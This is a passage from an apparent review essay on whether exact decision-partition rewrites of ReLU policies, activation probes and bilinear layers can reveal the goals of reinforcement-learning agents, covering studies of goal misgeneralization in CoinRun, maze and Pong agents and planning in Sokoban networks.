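| 10 | 0.003 | −0.013 |
| 11 | −0.004 | 0.018 |

The largest weight for reactive power belongs to bus 5, where the plant is. A well-known simple controller also sets reactive power using only the voltage at its own bus. Logemann and Veith therefore conclude that the agent learned to identify its own bus.

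The weights are weak evidence for this. Bus 5 leads buses 2 and 11 by only 0.001. Logemann and Veith attribute the large weight on bus 2 to its position near the transformer that feeds the area, but they don't explain the equally large weight on bus 11. For active power, bus 5 has only the fifth-largest weight in absolute size. If the weights were random, bus 5 would rank first for at least one of the two outputs about 19% of the time. One figure caption also places the plant at bus 4 instead of bus 5, and the reactive-power weight for bus 4 is −0.010.

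A bigger problem is that the voltages rise and fall together. Logemann and Veith note that the ten curves are very similar except for their scale. If all ten voltages always changed by the same amount, only the sum of the weights, which is 0.030 for reactive power, would affect the output. Moving the whole weight of bus 5 to bus 2 would then leave the agent's behavior unchanged, but a reader would conclude that the agent had identified a different bus.

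The agent also hardly reacts to the voltages. Over the two days that Logemann and Veith plot, its reactive power setting varied by about 1% and its active power setting by less than 0.02%, so the weights describe small corrections to a nearly constant setting. Training several agents, each with the plant at a different bus, would test the conclusion by showing whether the largest weight moves with the plant.

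### Two readings of MountainCar

The same paper includes an exact partition of a MountainCar policy. Because the policy has only two inputs, Logemann and Veith can plot the force as a surface over position and velocity, with the path of one run on top. For policies with more inputs, they propose a neighbor graph. Each region is a dot sized by its volume, and a line connects any two regions that touch, with its thickness showing how much their linear rules differ. In the MountainCar graph, the run starts in region 40 and passes through region 2, where the force is low, and region 26, where the force changes steeply. The agent receives its reward in region 19.

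To compare two rules, Logemann and Veith treat their coefficients as vectors and compute $1 - |\cos\alpha|$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. They want this measure to reveal sudden changes in control, but it ignores the vectors' length, so $a = 0.1v$ and $a = 10v$ count as identical although the second is 100 times as strong. It also ignores sign, so $a = v$ and $a = -v$ count as identical. Even a large difference between neighboring rules doesn't mean that the force jumps at their border, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

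The graph shows where the run earned its reward only because Logemann and Veith recorded the rewards separately. The partition contains forces, not rewards, so nobody could identify region 19 as the goal from the partition alone.

Orfanos and Lelis give a much shorter MountainCar policy with a single hidden unit, and therefore one test and two leaves. Velocity dominates the test, so they simplify it to whether the car is moving left. If it is, the car accelerates to the left. In the other leaf, velocity again dominates, and the acceleration to the right is so large that the policy clips it to the maximum. The whole policy reduces to pushing in the direction the car is already moving.

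When they ran this simplified rule as a policy, it scored 92.2 on average, compared with 92.8 for the exact tree. A score of 90 counts as solving the task. This is good evidence that they understood how the policy works. The simplified rule is not an exact rewrite, but the exact tree made it easy to find.

The hilltop isn't part of the rule, however. Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy to the car on every swing, so the same rule would suit an agent rewarded for building up speed or for reaching a flag on the opposite slope. Readers who know the task can see why the rule works, but they could predict everything the car will do from the rule alone, without knowing what the designers wanted it to reach.

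### Ranking the inputs

Larger trees can't be summarized so briefly. Monke and colleagues consider their exact trees too complex to understand because every test combines several inputs. They therefore summarize the leaves by feature importance. For each input, they calculate its effect, which is its coefficient in the leaf, $w_j$, and its contribution, which is that coefficient times the input's current value, $w_j x_j$.

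Monke and colleagues compared these numbers with the results of common explanation methods on functions with known coefficients. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the difference between a prediction and an average prediction among the input features. For a network trained to compute $|x|$, the tree gave the correct coefficients, −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. SHAP agreed after they corrected for its different baseline. LIME's values formed plateaus whose shape depended on its settings.

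For the second function, $4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, the tree gave the first input its correct effect of 4. Shapley Effects, a method that describes a whole dataset instead of one prediction, gave 0.057 for the first input and 0.0034 for the second. These scores measure how much of the output's variance each input causes, and variance grows with the square of the coefficient. If the inputs are independent and vary equally, the first should score 16 times as high as the second, and the measured ratio is about 17. The scores therefore seem correct as measures of variance, although Monke and colleagues say that whole-dataset methods misrepresent the relationship between the inputs.

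On real datasets, the tree and the global methods sometimes even ranked the inputs differently. Monke and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The tree's agreement with Shapley Effects was 0.83 for Iris, 0.005 for a car evaluation dataset and −0.41 for a forest type dataset.

Monke and colleagues also applied LIME and SHAP to both the network and its tree, which should give the same results because the two models are equivalent. On most classification tasks the results differed widely. They attribute the differences to the explanation methods, but the trees may be partly responsible. The trees have branches only for activation patterns that occur in the data, but LIME and SHAP alter the inputs to see how the output changes, and the altered inputs may produce other patterns.

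The numbers from the tree are exact, but they depend on choices unrelated to the policy, such as where position is measured from. In the first row of the car's table, the acceleration is $10 - 0.1x - 0.5v$. At position 90 and speed 1, position contributes −9 and the acceleration is 0.5. If position is measured from the station instead, the same rule becomes $-0.1x' - 0.5v$, with $x' = -10$, and position contributes +1, although the acceleration is still 0.5.

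Averages over regions can mislead too. Monke and colleagues calculate an input's global importance by weighting all regions equally, regardless of how many observations each contains. In the voltage controller, the region that the agent almost never enters would count as much as the one where it spends almost all its time. When they average effects, positive and negative values cancel, so the only input to $|x|$ would have a global effect of about zero.

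None of these tests involved an agent, and Monke and colleagues did not test whether the numbers help people. Their "ground truth" is the formula that the network applies, so it describes the network's output rather than any goal.

### Why this action and not another?

Woods and colleagues use the regions to explain why the policy chose a particular action. Their algorithm collects the inequalities that define the current region, adds the ones that make this action score highest, and then deletes any that are redundant.

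The speed-limit vehicle that can only drive or brake provides an example of such an explanation. At position 0 and speed 2, the region's inequalities are $p + v > 0$, $p \le 1$ and $p + v > 1$. The condition for braking adds $p + v > 1.5$, which makes the first and third unnecessary. So the vehicle brakes because $p \le 1$ and $p + v > 1.5$.

Woods and colleagues call such an explanation minimally complete. Both conditions are needed to describe the region, but one of them, $p \le 1$, is irrelevant to the decision to brake. At position 1.1 and the same speed, the vehicle also brakes. The condition is there only because a hidden unit switches at $p = 1$.

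Their second algorithm explains why the policy didn't choose another action. If the other action is possible somewhere in the same region, the answer is the difference between the two scores. In the example, this gives a short and useful answer: the vehicle would have driven if $p + v$ had been at most 1.5. Otherwise the algorithm searches other regions. It picks the region that differs in the fewest hidden units, which may not be the one with the smallest change in position or speed, so the answer may describe a very different situation.

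The paper contains no experiments. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations get longer as the network grows, that every inequality can involve every input, and that they still need feedback from users. They suggest listing a region's corners instead, and say this takes at most $2^d$ corners for $d$ inputs. That limit is wrong because a region with two inputs can be a pentagon, which has five corners.

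Other methods directly identify the inputs that determine a decision. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) looks for a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the agent's actions, whatever values the remaining inputs take. Suppose the vehicle stays between positions 0 and 1. At velocity 2 it brakes everywhere in that range, so velocity alone explains the decision. This removes the irrelevant position condition without listing any regions.

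Such calculations can be fast. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports 3,755 successful explanations of trained ReLU models, with average times between 0.06 and 0.31 seconds for the three kinds it tested. These models were not agents. For an agent, the method would identify the features that force an action, and some of those may only help the agent reach its goal.

### Large weights on irrelevant inputs

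Correlated inputs can also make a weight large for a reason that a reader wouldn't expect. Suppose the car's position sensor reads too high on warm days, and the error equals the reading of a thermometer. If $x_1$ is the sensor reading and $x_2$ the thermometer reading, the true position is $x_1 - x_2$, and a good policy would be

$$a = 0.1\,(100 - x_1 + x_2 - 5v).$$

Temperature now has as large a weight as position. The policy uses temperature only to correct the position sensor, though a reader could mistake the weight for a preference for warm weather. If the thermometer's reading were held fixed, the car would stop in the wrong place, so temperature is relevant to the goal even though the goal doesn't involve temperature.

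Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses the same structure, with one input that contains a signal plus a disturbance and another that contains only the disturbance. The second input contains no information about the signal by itself, but the best linear model gives it a nonzero weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a medical example in which a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. A model may still have to use age, because normal blood pressure depends on it.

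Explanation methods don't solve this problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for the importance that popular methods assign to each input in a simple two-input classification problem. Most of the methods gave some importance to the input that was unrelated to the classes. An exact rewrite has the same difficulty, because even the true weights of a linear model can be misleading about which inputs matter.

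### Pixels and named objects

When an agent learns from images, its inputs are pixels, which don't individually correspond to anything a person would name. In a fully connected network with 128 ReLUs and an image of 84 × 84 pixels, each region has 128 inequalities with 7,056 weights each, or about 900,000 weights in total. In a convolutional network, each inequality for the first layer covers only a small patch of the image, but those for later layers cover larger areas.

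A pixel's weight shows the effect of making that pixel brighter. When the ball moves, some pixels get brighter, others get darker, and the image may enter another region. To work out the effect of that movement, a reader has to know which pixels form the ball, and the tree doesn't contain this information.

The best example of a tree that exposed a problem used named objects as inputs. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Atari games, including Pong, in which two players use paddles to return a ball. The agents received the positions of objects and relations between them, such as the distance between the two paddles, instead of pixels. They trained a small ReLU network on these inputs. They mention Aytekin's result that such a network is equivalent to a tree, but they used VIPER to distill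 an approximate tree.

In the Pong tree, the agent chose its move by comparing the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. When they made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. The same happened to ordinary agents that learned from pixels, even though importance maps for those agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that the agents relied on the relevant objects. After Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained the agent, it could play whether the opponent was visible or not.

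This discovery required named inputs and an experiment that separated the ball from the paddle, but not an exact tree. Even with an exact tree, the same experiment would have been necessary. The two objects have a correlation above 99%, so a network can divide its weights between them in many ways and still play almost identically.

Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment. The agent may have been trying to keep its paddle level with the opponent's, or to hit the ball, using the opponent's paddle to locate it. The tree fits both descriptions. The user-study material in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows people policies for Pong and asks whether changing an element of the state, such as the player's vertical position, would affect the agent's decision. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be unable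 to tell which description is right.

### Different goals with the same policy

If two goals call for the same action in every state, an agent trained for either one can end up with the same weights and therefore the same tree. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward from its behavior, have shown how common this is.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies policies that give every action some probability and earn a bonus for acting randomly. The paper proves that for any such policy $\pi$, someone can choose any value $v(s)$ for each state and find a reward that fits both. Here a state's value is the total future reward and bonus that the agent expects from it. In this setting, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

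$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the bonus, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards and $s'$ is the next state.

For example, suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B. Button A takes it to room A and button B to room B, or leaves it there if it is already in that room. It presses button B 80% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, both of these rewards produce that policy:

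| Room | Button | Reward if both rooms have value 0 | Reward if room A has value 10 and room B has value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | −1.61 | 3.39 |
| A | B | −0.22 | 9.78 |
| B | A | −1.61 | −6.61 |
| B | B | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Under the first reward, the agent has a mild preference for button B and doesn't care where it is. Under the second, it is much better off in room A, but it earns the most by leaving. If someone swapped the wires behind the buttons and retrained the agent, it would still press button B 80% of the time under the first reward, but would press it almost always under the second. Nobody could have predicted which would happen by studying the original policy, because the two rewards produced identical behavior.

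This argument applies to every description of a policy's behavior, including a record of everything the agent would do. An exact rewrite is such a description, so it can't show which features matter to the agent's goal without further assumptions, such as that the goal is simple.

Ambiguity about the reward doesn't always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding the one true reward is often unnecessary if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. An engineer who wants to know what a finished policy will do can look up its actions and ignore its reward. Differences between the plausible rewards matter if the agent will keep learning or if someone will train a new agent on the inferred reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change to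 a reward that leaves the best policies unchanged, and notes that combining behavior from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity.

### States outside the training data

The best argument for using an exact rewrite to study goals is that many goals agree only in the states the agent met during training. Suppose the car receives the station's position $g$ as an input, but the station was always at 100 during training. Three policies would then behave identically:

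| Policy | Acceleration | Where the car stops if the station is at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $0.1\,(100 - x - 5v)$ | 100 |
| Following | $0.1\,(g - x - 5v)$ | 200 |
| Mixed | $0.1\,(50 + 0.5g - x - 5v)$ | 150 |

A tree distilled from training runs can't distinguish them, because the input $g$ never changed in the data and the tree would have no test for it. The exact formulas differ in the coefficient of $g$, which is 0, 0.1 or 0.05. In a network with several regions, a reader would also have to check which leaf applies when the station is at 200.

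It would be easier, though, to find out by running the original network with the station at 200. An exact rewrite shows no more about a single input than running the network does, but it covers whole regions of inputs at once. It could show that the car would stop at the station wherever the station is between 0 and 200, or find the one range of positions for which it wouldn't.

No published study seems to have used the unvisited regions of an exact partition to identify an agent's goal. The closest work compares several policies with each other. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, start from the idea that there are many ways to be wrong but few ways to be right, so networks that agree in unfamiliar situations are probably right. They train several networks that differ only in their random seeds. For each pair, they calculate the largest difference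 between the outputs over a chosen set of inputs $\Psi$:

$$\max_{x \in \Psi}\; d\big(N_1(x), N_2(x)\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. To find this maximum, they ask a verification program whether any input in $\Psi$ produces a difference of at least some amount, and narrow the amount down by repeated halving. Each network's disagreement score is its average over all its pairs. The method removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores and repeats the process with the rest.

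On CartPole, Amir and colleagues trained 16 policies on a platform that extended 2.4 units to either side of the center, then allowed positions up to 10 units away. All 16 did well in training, but only five did on the longer platform. The method kept three policies, all from those five. For Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, they allowed starting speeds of up to 8 times the connection's capacity, compared with 1.5 times in training. Seven of 16 agents coped with this, and the method removed all nine that didn't. A version that searched for disagreements by following gradients often kept bad policies because it missed the inputs where the disagreement was largest. Searching the input range completely therefore made a practical difference, although Amir and colleagues never built a tree.

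A later paper, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), adds a test on networks that learn arithmetic.

However, agreement doesn't show that the policies have the right goal. For station positions between 100 and 200, the fixed and following policies in the table differ by up to 10, and each differs from the mixed policy by up to 5. The disagreement score is 7.5 for the fixed and following policies and 5 for the mixed policy. The method would therefore rate the mixed policy best, although it stops halfway between the old station and the new one. With more policies, the correct ones might form a majority, but training can teach all of them the same mistake. In Pong, agents trained with different algorithms all failed when the opponent disappeared.

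### Finding realistic states

Most regions that an agent never visits are of no interest, because no observation could fall into them. Learning about an agent's goal requires finding the unvisited regions that could matter in use. Amir and colleagues set the input ranges by hand. For CartPole, they widened the range for the cart's position and kept the training limits for its speed and for the pole's angle and rotation. This works when each input has a clear meaning and the engineer knows what is likely to change. But the ranges can allow combinations of inputs that never occur, especially for Aurora, whose 30 inputs are three statistics from each of the last ten time steps. Two policies might then give different outputs only for histories that are impossible.

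Woods and colleagues suggest walking outward from known regions to find others that the agent could reach in practice. The walk stays near familiar observations at first, but crossing a border shows only that a hidden unit has switched, not that the environment can produce the new observation. The training data can also show where the policy has had little training. Monke and colleagues build trees that record how many samples reached each leaf, and they suggest collecting more data for leaves with few samples. But these trees have no leaves for unvisited regions.

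Changing the simulator is more reliable, because every observation it produces is possible in the changed environment. Delfosse and colleagues did this in Pong, hiding the opponent in one version and making it stop moving after it returned the ball in another. They chose these changes because a short, distilled tree had drawn their attention to the opponent's paddle. An exact rewrite could then help check whether the agent's response in a few altered games holds for every position of the ball and the paddles. Current tools can do this for a small network with named inputs, and a verification program might do it without building the exact tree.

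## Do studies of internal activations find goals better than the partition does?

The car that still stops at 100 after someone moves the station to 200 is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Other researchers then searched for goals in one of that paper's networks by examining its activations (the outputs of its hidden units) instead of its regions.

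### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent sees only pixels and is rewarded only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior.

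Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that just moves and jumps to the right at random. Even that policy gets many coins, because they are often in its path.

To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One assumes that the agent pursues some reward $R$, and the other that it follows some arbitrary policy $d$:

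$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or policy. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. They checked this on artificial paths across a grid. For paths to the goal's old position, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 and 30, so pursuit of a goal was the far better explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, they were 72 and 69. In large environments the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

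As with the Pong agents, more than one goal may fit the CoinRun agent's behavior. It might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it each of the 114 times it got there, which favors moving right. But the agent's critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Inferring the actor's goal from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong answer, that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

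Later work concentrated on preventing agents from learning the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins elsewhere too. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to derive two candidate rewards from images of the new levels. After a person picked the right one and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward also helps. None of these methods shows what an existing network has learned.

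### Moving the cheese inside a network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and its input is a color image of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The network uses ReLUs and max-pooling, so in principle it can be rewritten exactly as a decision partition.

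When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes toward the top right corner. Mini and colleagues found that the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separate. A simple statistical model using only three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice between the two goals depended partly on the layout of the maze.

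A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the image. By looking at these maps, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They then replaced those activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

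They could also often send the agent toward a chosen part of the maze by setting the corresponding activation, one of 32,768, to 5.5. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to a target. Averaged over all targets in small mazes, the result was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. This control is only partial, because an agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.695 has about a 3% chance of completing a ten-step route without a mistake.

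The edit applies, inside the network, the same test that identified the station's position as the car's goal, since changing one number changes the destination. Changing a single pixel could not do this. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese, and Mini and colleagues did not find them. They also could not fully explain the effects of larger edits. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

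### Plans in Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies examine DRC, a recurrent network that runs through its three layers three times before each move. Its units have smooth gates, like those of an LSTM, so it cannot be rewritten exactly with linear rules.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board. Their predictions also improved when the agent had extra time before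 its first move.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with two routes for a box. They added the probes' own weight vectors to the activations, to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random vectors of similar size:

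| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult levels, using a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations to match a different box direction changed the agent's move to match in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. A probe for the next target was much less accurate, and edits based on it worked only 13.2% of the time, even by the more generous measure. The agent's route was therefore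 much easier to detect with probes than its target.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were unnecessary. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 directly record where boxes or the agent will move. Erasing the stored values of these channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% achieved with the earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probe's lower figures to the weight probes give to channels that are merely correlated with the plan.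 The same problem made the voltage controller's weights hard to interpret.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Certain weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. To test this account, they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. The network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level.

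This analysis showed that the activations don't reflect a route's length, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step and so favors shorter routes. This fact about the agent's goal is easy to miss from its behavior, because the agent usually takes the shorter route. It does so because that route connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

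They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare the values of several plans and pick the best. The newer study shows routes competing, but the winner depends partly on which route connects first. Whether that counts as searching for the best plan depends on how search is defined. The evidence for planning is strong either way, but 21 channels have no label, and the labeled ones don't account for every move.

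### What the channels and the leaves provide

The 11 cheese channels are useful because the same description applies to thousands of mazes. The network's inputs are pixels, so no fixed part of its exact partition would correspond to the cheese. Nobody could write out that partition either, because complete enumerations have so far covered only networks with up to about ten inputs.

Activation studies can reveal much more about an agent's goals than the partition does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes can recover the goal's location and plans several moves long from the activations of language models acting in grid worlds.

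But researchers have to think of "cheese" or "box direction" before they can train a probe or label a channel for it, so they may miss a goal that nobody thought of. The results are also averages over test cases. Knowing the 11 channels doesn't let anyone prove that the agent will go to the cheese in a particular kind of maze, whereas a complete partition would.

### Regions as units of meaning

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, tried to interpret the regions themselves because single units often respond to unrelated things. One unit in an image classifier, for example, responded to both dog noses and metal poles.

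Black and colleagues divide the activations of a hidden layer, rather than the network's inputs, into regions, using the activation patterns of the units from that layer onward. The network usually applies similar linear rules in neighboring regions. The researchers therefore propose a group of nearby regions as the basic unit of meaning, to avoid interpreting a huge number of regions one by one.

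They tested the idea on an image classifier and on GPT-2 language models, which have only approximate regions because their units are smooth. Grouping similar patterns produced recognizable categories, such as "http" with "https", or different terms for patients in medical trials. But grouping the activations directly also worked, and a standard method for finding meaningful directions gave mostly clear results, so it is unclear how much the regions added.

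Black and colleagues also expected more region borders between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They found this, by a small margin, in the trained classifier but not in an untrained one. Another prediction was only partly correct, because when they multiplied a layer's activations by larger and larger numbers, the classifier's answer often changed where there were few borders. They write that they are "not sure" whether the method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

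None of these tests involved an agent. Cohan and colleagues found that region borders were about as dense along random paths as along a trained agent's path, which is a reason for caution. However, they measured regions of the input space and did not compare situations that call for different actions.

Nobody seems to have published a replication or rebuttal of the polytope lens. Related ideas have reappeared in research on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) proves that the inputs that activate one of these features form a union of linear regions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studies when overlaps between activation regions can separate concepts that no single ReLU can, which is close to what Black and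 colleagues hoped for. But these are regions of the autoencoder, not of the network it is meant to explain. *SplInterp* (2025), which also analyzes autoencoders geometrically, cites evidence that features from a transformer with random weights can score about as well on interpretability as those from a trained one.

### Exact formulas without regions

A bilinear layer avoids regions altogether. Each of its units computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. A unit that multiplies $p + v$ by $p - v$, for instance, outputs $p^2 - v^2$ for every position and velocity. More generally, if the sums have no added constants, any weighted combination of the layer's outputs can be written as

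$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the input, $Q$ is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, and the $e_i$ are perpendicular directions in the input space. The numbers $\lambda_i$ show how strongly each direction raises or lowers the output. In the example, the directions are position and velocity, and their strengths are 1 and −1. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses this formula to find the input directions that matter most for a chosen output.

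Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, applied the idea to agents. They replaced the ReLUs in a simplified version of the maze agent's architecture with bilinear layers and trained it on four games, where it performed about as well as the ReLU version. They then trained probes to detect cheese at one square, which reached about 99% accuracy in much of the network, and used the formula to split a probe into simpler filters. One filter responded most strongly at the cheese but also to other patterns, which a second filter suppressed. This pair explains only part of the probe, because the probe's strongest component accounted for 30% of its variance, and reaching 90% took 16 components.

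The evidence that the agent uses these filters is weak. Oozeer and colleagues report that it solved mazes normally when each channel kept only its two strongest filters. But a channel that multiplies two weighted sums has at most two filters, because the product can be written as $p^2 - v^2$. This test therefore removed nothing. A more informative test kept only one direction per action in the final layer, and the agent still solved nearly every maze. None of the reported tests removed just the cheese filters to see whether the agent stopped going to the cheese.

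The formula is also exact only for one layer at a time. Each further bilinear layer doubles the highest power in the overall formula, so ten layers can produce terms of degree 1,024. The agent's max-pooling layers also divide the input into regions again. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) adds that the method requires changing the architecture and that a single direction may still have several meanings. However, it suggests adapting existing language models to the method by replacing their activation functions and training them a little further.

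### Testing both approaches on one agent

Oozeer and colleagues came closest to combining an exact description with a search for concepts, but no published study seems to have applied both an exact partition and activation edits to the same agent. A small version of CoinRun would make this possible. The inputs could be the agent's position, its speed, the coin's position and the end of the level. With only four inputs, existing programs could feasibly list all the regions of a small ReLU network. Mixing the four numbers in a fixed way would imitate pixels, because no single input would give the coin's position.

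Researchers could train many such agents, some with the coin at the end of every training level and others with it there in most or only a few. One team would receive each agent's partition and another its activations. Both would predict where the agent would go when the coin was somewhere new. A third team could only run the agent in a few new levels, because this may be the way to find the goal with the least effort.

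The partition could also measure how much an activation study had missed. Suppose the second team concludes that one direction $u$ in a hidden layer, with length 1, carries the coin's position. In each region $r$, let $j_r$ be the change in that layer's activations when the coin moves by one unit, and $g_r$ the effect of those activations on the action. The coin's total effect on the action is $g_r \cdot j_r$, and the part that doesn't pass through $u$ is

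$$g_r \cdot j_r - (g_r \cdot u)(u \cdot j_r).$$

If this is zero in every region, the team has found every way the coin affects the action at that layer. If it is large in some regions, the agent also tracks the coin in other ways, and the partition shows when this matters. Mini and colleagues had no such measure for their 11 channels.
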